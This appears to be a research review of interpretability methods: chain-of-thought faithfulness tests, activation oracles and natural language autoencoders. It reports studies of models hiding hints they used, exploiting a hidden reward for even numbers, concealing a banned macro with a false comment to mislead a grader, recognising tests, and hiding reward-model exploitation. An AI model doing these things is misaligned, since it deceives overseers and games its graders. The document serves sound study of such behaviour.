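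The best-known results are from Chen and colleagues (2025), who used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that included it, so length isn't a sign of openness. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

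Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 don't apply to all models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. The rates also depend on who or what classifies the cases. Three automatic methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

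### Unfaithful or incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since a text that leaves out the hint may still be right about what it includes. To see whether the text matters when it omits the hint, they separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Write p for the probability of the hinted answer, "old text" for the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and "new text" for the reasoning it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it:

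direct effect = p(hint, old text) − p(no hint, old text)

effect through the text = p(no hint, new text) − p(no hint, old text)

Suppose p is 0.1 with no hint and the old text. If replacing only the text raises p to 0.4, the effect through the text is 0.3, because the hint itself is absent in both cases.

In each of three small models, and on each of three sets of questions, the professor's hint clearly affected the answer through the written reasoning. But when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting code, its direct effect on the answer, bypassing the reasoning, was generally larger, which fits rationalisation better.

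Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try repeatedly. With 16 attempts, gemma-3-4b had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the reasoning is incomplete. This is weaker evidence, because a mention in one attempt doesn't make the reasoning in the other 15 more complete. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer would want to know that it came from a professor's suggestion. They can't learn this from a text that argues for B without mentioning the professor, even if the argument did affect the answer.

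### Decisions that come before the reasoning

The truncation test, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, cuts a model's reasoning short and makes the model answer. If the answer is the same as with the full reasoning, the missing text wasn't needed to produce it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran this test before the first sentence and after every sentence to find out when the answer stopped changing. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer never changed, ignoring brief flips.

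| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 73.1% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 80.2% | 97.3% |
| Problems with numerical answers | 23.5% | 37.5% | 14.6% |

Averaged over all the tasks, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

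A truncation test cuts a model's reasoning short and forces an answer. This shows what the model would answer at that point, which isn't necessarily a settled decision. The later text might include a check that could have changed the answer but happened to confirm it. The test counts such a check as redundant, even though it is part of how the model reached its answer.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, compared models' written reasoning with their activations. The models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Probes read the activation just before the first token of reasoning. Given one case where the model would call a tool and one where it wouldn't, the probes scored the tool-calling case higher more than 90% of the time on both sets of tasks.

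The probes might only have detected whether a suitable tool was available, so Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the models' activations. They calculated the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool", then added or subtracted a multiple of it. At the strongest setting on one set of tasks, adding it made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the cases where it otherwise wouldn't have, and subtracting it prevented 49% of its calls. For GLM-Z1-9B, the figures on these tasks were 21% and 11%. A direction taken from an unrelated task changed no decisions.

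In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. The model normally reasoned that it couldn't play music and told the user so. After the intervention, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that only the volume function was available, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100.

Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of the cases where Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool on this set of tasks. They judged that the model had invented facts, settings or intentions to support the call in 53 of these, and that it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds in the other five. As in the experiment with faces, the researchers knew why the decision had changed, and the explanation gave a different reason.

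The experiment doesn't rule out that the text affected the decision, because the intervention continued while the model wrote. Adding the direction changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model wrote out its reasoning, but 29% when it didn't. The writing may have strengthened the direction's effect, although it also gave the intervention more tokens to act on.

### When the model has to write

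Choosing a tool is often easy enough that a model can do it without writing anything. Defenders of written reasoning reply that harder tasks are different, and the design of a transformer supports their argument. Information moves up through a fixed number of layers, and an ordinary model can only return a result to the first layer by writing a token and reading it back in. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than the layers can handle, some of its intermediate results have to pass through the text.

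The results on the numerical problems in the table fit this argument. Not counting brief flips, the models changed their answers while writing in 62–87% of cases, depending on the model. Datta and colleagues also ran harder tests, including problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. Answers changed more often on these, but the models still wrote 32–67% of their tokens after the last change.

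These results show that the model's answer developed as it wrote, but not that the written steps mean what they appear to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in a form people can't read. Lanham and colleagues tested the steps more directly by inserting mistakes into them, and found that the answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

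Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model's behaviour even when it doesn't exactly match the internal process. If a model writes that it plans to cheat on a test, the warning is useful even if the text leaves out some of the causes.

### Using written reasoning as an answer key

A model's chain of thought is an obvious but unreliable check on a justification recovered from its activations. For 36 + 59, this check would have accepted the school method and rejected the account that interventions supported. Agreement with the chain of thought isn't conclusive either, because a method for reading activations could produce the same plausible but false story as the model's text. Šekrst and Geld point out that the choice-blindness researchers could identify false explanations only because they had recorded the original choice separately.

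A individual written step can be used as evidence once a test shows that it affected the model's answer. In the earlier problem about crosswords and sudokus, the last step was 30 + 40 = 70. If a model had written out its working, a researcher could change the 30 to 35 before that step and let the model continue. If the model then answers 75, the written number affected the answer, and a recovered justification that omits it is incomplete. If the model still answers 70, the result is ambiguous, because it may have ignored the written number or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

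A step's absence from the text is much weaker evidence. Suppose a recovered justification includes "a professor suggested B" and the model's written reasoning doesn't mention this. Checking the justification against the text would count that step as an error, but the hint test shows that models often leave out such causes. To find out whether the suggestion affected the answer, a researcher would have to remove it from the prompt and see whether the model still answers B.

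## Descriptions written by a trained decoder

Researchers can also train a language model, called a trained decoder, to describe the activations of the model under study (the target model) in words. The decoder writes whole sentences, so it could state the connections between concepts that readers of a vocabulary projection have to supply themselves. It works on saved activations, so its text doesn't affect the target model's answer, unlike some chains of thought.

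Training data is hard to find because nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions. One solution is to train the decoder on questions that someone can answer from the text the target model was reading. Another is to judge a description by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it.

### Decoders that answer questions

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt took the question-answering approach in *LatentQA* (2024). Their training examples came from conversations in which the target model had a hidden instruction:

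1. Instruct the target model to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and save its activations from a conversation.
2. Have a language model that can see the instruction answer questions about the target's behaviour, such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
3. Train the decoder to give the same answers from the activations, without seeing the conversation.

The answers in step 2 are informed guesses about what the activations contain. An activation saved from one word of a conversation may not contain the fact the question is about.

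Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mix of about a million examples:

| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden instruction | 64,000 | An answer such as "formal and professional" |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 336,000 | Whether a statement is true, a review is positive, and so on |
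| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | The words just before or after the activation |

The last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

The oracle's prompt contains the question and a placeholder token for each activation. At an early layer, the researchers add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

new activation = h + |h| × (v ÷ |v|)

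Here |h| is the length of the vector h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), its length is 20, so v ÷ |v| is (0, 1) and the new activation is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so one oracle can read activations of very different sizes. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h with v at this layer instead, the activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

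### The secret-word test

Other researchers had trained 20 models to play a guessing game. Each gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never writes it. If someone types "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", the model gives a harmless reply. Karvonen and colleagues saved activations from this exchange and asked an oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

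The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had learned only from the original model's activations, before anyone trained that model to keep a secret. So it must have got some information about the word from the activations it was given. But most of its answers were wrong, and because its training hadn't taught it to express uncertainty, readers would struggle to tell which ones.

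Oracles can often answer a question by inferring the nearby text, which researchers call text inversion. To test whether oracles could do more, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people. They saved activations from prompts containing only a person's name and asked oracles for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so the facts may not have been firmly present in the activations.

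### Why users find oracles hard to use

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list invented details and vagueness among the main problems, and add that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. Some users have reported that an oracle asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems kept giving 10 or 12, even when the right answer was −8,369. In another test, they gave an oracle activations from neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in solutions both to complete problems and to problems with a piece of information missing. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, so its answers hardly reflected any difference in the target's state.

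Bauer and colleagues retrained oracles with better questions, text written by the target model, activations from more layers and a changed injection formula. They report substantial gains in ease of use but only marginal ones in capability.

Anthropic's summary of the oracle work notes that an oracle's answer can be true even when the target model does not represent it. Suppose a target model represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might combine the clues and answer "Irish". The answer would be correct, but it would be wrong to list "the user is Irish" among the target's reasons.

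### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took the other approach. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a piece of English text. The system has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

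- The **verbalizer** is a complete copy. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the activation itself goes in where the starting list for one token would normally be. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages.
- The **reconstructor** is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned multiplication and addition convert its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

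Write h for the original activation and ĥ for the rebuilt one. Training tries to minimise

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

which is the squared distance between the two, averaged over many activations and descriptions. The target model doesn't change. Nobody has to provide correct descriptions or choose questions in advance, so a description can bring up something the researchers hadn't thought to ask about. It also comes without a leading question. An oracle asked whether the user is Russian could simply guess, but an autoencoder that brings up Russian has had no such prompt.

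### A warm start on summaries

Plain copies of the target model don't work, because the verbalizer has not been trained on activations in place of words and produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with ordinary training. They cut off passages at random points and saved the target's activation at the last token. They had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of each passage that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

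One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary included the historical subject, the formal style and the need to finish the dynasty's name, Joseon. Claude saw only the text, not the target's activation, so it had to imagine what a model would be processing. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Rewarding useful descriptions

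In the main stage of training, the reconstructor continues to learn by ordinary error correction, with the verbalizer's descriptions as its input. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly to reduce the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead train it with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

For one activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reward for each is minus its reconstruction error. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and three descriptions lead to these results (ignoring a logarithm that the researchers apply to the reward):

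| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| B | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| C | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The average reward is −0.14. In the version for open models, training makes A and B more likely because their rewards are above the average, and makes C less likely. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone checked the description against the passage.

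Nothing in the loss requires readable English either. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, training also includes a penalty which, as Šekrst and Geld explain, compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with those it had after the warm start. With p for a token's current probability and q for its earlier one, the standard formula is

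penalty = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all tokens

If two tokens each had a probability of 0.5 and still do, the penalty is 0. If their probabilities are now 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.37. The verbalizer can change its wording only if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty.

### How much of the activation survives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

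variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that ignored the descriptions and always output the mean activation would score 0. For example, if the only two activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it.

| Activation | Rebuilt after warm start | Squared error | Rebuilt after full training | Squared error |
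|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.32 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.32 | | 0.14 |

In this made-up example, the variance explained is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36 after the warm start and 1 − 0.14 ÷ 0.5 = 0.72 after full training. In the real experiments, the warm start typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

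In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports similar figures, with a rise from 53% to about 78% during reinforcement learning on an open model. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe a website where anyone can try Anthropic's autoencoders for the open models Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions became more informative during training. They chose cases where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation that could be inferred from the text. Scores improved on all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for the Opus 4.6 descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the results compare stages of training but don't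 show that the activations are necessary.

The method takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each activation also takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Checking for a hidden code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, so they could develop a private code. For example, the order of the passages in a description could carry information that a human reader would not notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French. If information were hidden in the order or exact wording, these changes should make reconstruction much worse. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow during training.

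Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, did much more damage. But both changes remove content, so the damage isn't clear evidence of a code.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) independently tested one of the released autoencoders. A model not involved in the training rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning. The rewritten descriptions scored only 2.1% on a scale where 0% is the original description and 100% is a description of a different activation.

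These tests make a code based on order or exact wording unlikely, but they don't rule out one based on content. If the verbalizer always mentioned a king to indicate some unrelated property of the activation, a good French translation would still mention the king.

### A rhyme changed from rabbit to mouse

A description of an activation can give a topic (what the text is about), a prediction (what the model is likely to write) or a reason (something that helped cause the output). The warm start favours topics and predictions because it focuses on features of a passage that help predict the next words. A description that sounds like a reason therefore needs a separate causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main case studies with other methods, partly because the descriptions often include false details.

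One case repeats an earlier finding about rhymes. Claude Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The rabbit is a prediction, or perhaps a plan if the model uses it to choose its words.

To find out, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations gave them a direction to add to the real one:

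new activation = h + α × |h| × (difference ÷ |difference|)

Suppose the rebuilt activations are (0.8, 0.2) for the original description and (0.5, 0.6) for the edited one. The difference is (−0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. If h has length 1 and the strength α is 0.5, the researchers add (−0.3, 0.4) to h. Taking the difference cancels errors common to both reconstructions.

When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". In one example, the line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

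The state at the line break therefore affects the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might just have made that word more likely wherever the model could fit it in. Replacing the activation with the rebuilt "mouse" version, instead of adding a difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the autoencoder may not read the layer that matters most for the rhyme.

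### A calculator that returned the wrong answer

In another case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

According to the descriptions, the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer instead of the tool's. This counts as a reason because it concerns where the output came from. The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem, before it called the tool. The final answer drew on both results, but more strongly on the model's own. The graph and the descriptions agree on the source of the answer, although they come from very different methods.

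The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from but doesn't settle whether the model was being deceptive.

### A reward changed to a penalty

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions that included a line of code giving a reward for even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number.

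The descriptions mentioned the reward for even numbers and the possibility that this was a test. They also suggested that the model was considering both odd and even answers. To test whether the reward was a reason for the choice, the researchers edited the descriptions at one token of the instructions to say that even numbers led to a penalty. They then added the resulting difference to the activation at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random direction, and it still always answered with a number.

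This test is better than the rhyme test because the edit didn't contain the output it produced. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty", and the model switched from an even number to an odd one. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation before it chose a number.

Šekrst and Geld offer a more cautious interpretation. The added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lead to a penalty. The state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the intervention would affect all three in the same way. In Chalmers's terms, the experiment gives evidence about the proposition but not the attitude. The justification "the instructions reward even numbers" is therefore better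 supported than "the model believes it will get a reward".

The effect was also fragile. Small changes to the prompt affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the result didn't seem to replicate on the model's public version.

A similar case occurred during the training of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Its instructions for a programming task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the line was meant to mislead the grader. Without an intervention like the one on the reward, this explanation is only plausible.

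### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian, and long before the reply, the descriptions had suggested that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

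The same pattern appeared in all five conversations examined, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions persistently referred to the language of the eventual reply and hardly ever to other foreign languages. They therefore gave a prediction of the reply's language and a possible reason for it, that the model took the user to be a native speaker.

The descriptions didn't explain why the model had learned to look for a user's "real" language. The researchers guessed that someone had translated prompts into English for training but left the answers in the original language. They then searched the training data and found examples like this, which supports their guess. A more direct test would be to train the model without the faulty examples and see whether the habit disappears.

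### Awareness of being tested

Companies test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and the results are less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair, and had the chance to blackmail him but declined. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

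Because nobody can directly check what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it more or less likely to believe it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a language model judge the description for each token. A response counted as test-aware if even one description referred to a test in the right way. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on 97% of them.

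This rule makes false alarms a concern. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of descriptions at random, about 39% of responses would have at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. There were three:

- **Tests and real use.** The rate should be higher in tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding, 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on Claude's website. In another sample of real use, 2 of 50 coding sessions had flags, and both were about designing tests.
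- **Steering.** The researchers calculated the difference between activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and for a matched prompt without this information. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the difference raised the rate of test awareness and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote test questions to sound more natural. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Across 11 evaluations, the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

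The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations in the first comparison, and on seven of those the model's written text never mentioned a test. The descriptions therefore contain information that the written reasoning leaves out. But the measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the model's own text did, apparently because it samples only 50 tokens from responses that are thousands of tokens long.

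Šekrst and Geld point out that all three results would also occur if the state represented something else that differs between tests and real use, such as artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The descriptions therefore give at least a topic, which is that the text resembles a test, and may also report a belief that the model is being tested. Neither would be a reason for the model's good behaviour unless changing the state also changed the behaviour, and these comparisons measured only the descriptions.

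A researcher could instead put the question directly to an oracle. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a purpose-built model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the options reversed because their order can affect the answer. A direct question guarantees an answer on the subject, but it also suggests what that answer should be. In experiments with question-answering decoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could shift scores by 10% in either direction.

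### Finding a hidden motive

The last test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional study from the University of Oxford. The study described 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught this model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

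Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the auditor and could talk to the chatbot and use tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the chatbot had learned that its odd habits exploited reward models. According to Anthropic, an auditor with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the chatbot's internals.

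In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the chatbot's activations. The descriptions linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models, which also explain the chatbot's other habits. A sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a small number of recurring features, produced a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive for adding it.

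When the auditor could search the early training data, which included the fictional study, it did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder's descriptions didn't help. The descriptions also didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the chatbot's odd habits.

It is unclear whether the motive came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered chatbot, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. It might have read "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and added the connection to reward models from its weights. This makes little difference to an auditor, who wants to know what the chatbot has learned, because the verbalizer inherited that knowledge, but it matters to someone who wants to know why the chatbot put chocolate in one particular recipe.

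Some evidence suggests that the activations contributed. An autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while the descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases. Both autoencoders started from the same chatbot, so memory alone doesn't easily explain the difference. A further test could give the verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes a chocolate recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models, the verbalizer would be supplying a reason that was absent from the target model.

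## Whether rebuilding an activation shows that its description is true

A natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score doesn't show whether a description is true. The descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. For the carrot poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got descriptions that referred to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which wasn't in the prompt.

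### The argument from identification

Šekrst and Geld argue that the score can't establish that a description is true:

1. The reconstruction test rewards words for helping to locate an activation among all the possible ones.
2. Words can locate an activation and still be wrong about what it does.
3. So a description can pass the test and be false.

Their example is a state that becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". A decoder might write that the state responds to these words and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the state and the second describes its role, but the reconstructor may need only the first. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt activation.

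Here is how that could go, with made-up numbers. The original activation is (1, 0), and the state really does soften bad news.

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 |
| The same, and the model is softening bad news | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.05 |
| The same, and the model is estimating the reader's social class | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 |

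The description with the false claim gets the best score. Researchers could tell the three descriptions apart by suppressing the state, because only the second predicts that the model will then deliver bad news more bluntly.

A description can also be true without explaining anything. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld compare the test to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out but be wrong about what the suspect did.

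One reply is that words about a state's role do affect reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, the rebuilt activation moved far enough to change the model's answer. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but respond that the new word mapped to a different region of the possible activations, and that researchers learned what this region does by watching the model's answers. A word that mapped to the same region but misdescribed it would have scored just as high.

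This seems right, but their conclusion that the score is completely insensitive to claims about a state's role can't be true if such claims can change the reconstruction. Suppose a model has one activation for "sorry" when it apologises and another when it quotes someone else's apology. Describing the role would then help to tell the two apart, and getting the role wrong could lower the score.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a good score doesn't prove a description is true. The score could still be useful evidence if true claims usually improved it much more than false ones, and several groups have now measured whether they do.

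### Deleting and changing claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model pick out the checkable claims in descriptions from Claude Opus 4.6 and compare them with the text Opus had been reading. Claims about themes, such as "the text concerns Korean historical records", were right more often than claims about details, such as quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one description named a particular set of Korean royal annals that didn't appear in the text, which was about Korean historical records. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers trusted them more.

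They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

Šekrst and Geld think this pattern supports their first premise. False claims that were nearly right did better than those that were far off. A measure of closeness to the text would produce this result, but a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike. True claims would do best on either measure, because nothing is closer to the text than a correct statement about it.

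Training doesn't necessarily remove false claims, even if they contribute less to reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about as frequent throughout training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and found that the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose as reconstruction improved.

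In the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, this share was between 76% and 93%. "Unsupported" is broader than "false" because it includes guesses that the text neither confirms nor contradicts. But many of the claims were plainly invented. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

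Given only one of these descriptions, another language model could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options 97–99% of the time. A description can evidently contain many invented details and still identify the text it came from.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B by changing them instead of deleting them. Replacing a claim with a false alternative clearly lowered the reconstruction score in only about 2% of cases. This is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control test, it detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on the score, but masking their content words made it collapse. The score seems to depend on the gist of the text and hardly at all on particular facts.

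### A line-up of rival descriptions

Denamganaï ran a more direct test of whether the score can separate a true description from a false one. It also used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B:

1. Take an activation from near the end of each of 40 real chatbot conversations, and have the verbalizer describe it. Treat this description as the true account.
2. Add up to eight rival descriptions.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild an activation from every description, and score each one by how closely the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the original.
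4. Count how often the true account outscores a rival.

The score in step 3 is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Guessing in step 4 would give 50%.

Denamganaï first compared the true account with descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the true account won all 320 comparisons. For another set of rivals, a language model rewrote the true account to make one claim false. In one case it changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A language model judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of these rewrites, and Denamganaï used only those. In the 35 conversations that remained, the true account won 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points, 95% interval 47% to 73%), which is compatible with guessing.

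The angles show why. The table gives the average increase in the angle between the rebuilt activation and the original.

| Change to the true account | Increase in angle | How often the true account won |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a description of another activation | 23.86° | 100% |
| Lightly paraphrased, with the same meaning | 1.78° | Not compared |
| One claim made false | 0.06° | 60.2% |
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° | 48–51% |

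Rebuilding the activation from a true account in different words lost more than rebuilding it from a false account in nearly the same words. The slight advantage over false accounts may still be real, since it was absent for mechanical word swaps, which didn't necessarily make any claim false.

Denamganaï designed the test to favour the autoencoder. The reconstructor had trained alongside the verbalizer and could compare its reconstruction with the real activation. A poor result under these conditions suggests that human readers, who have only the text, would also do poorly.

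However, the test relies on the verbalizer's own description being true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from a released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim is false, the test compares two false claims, and the expected result is about 50%. The 60.2% could therefore understate how well the score separates true claims from false ones. A better version would start from claims that someone had checked against the conversation.

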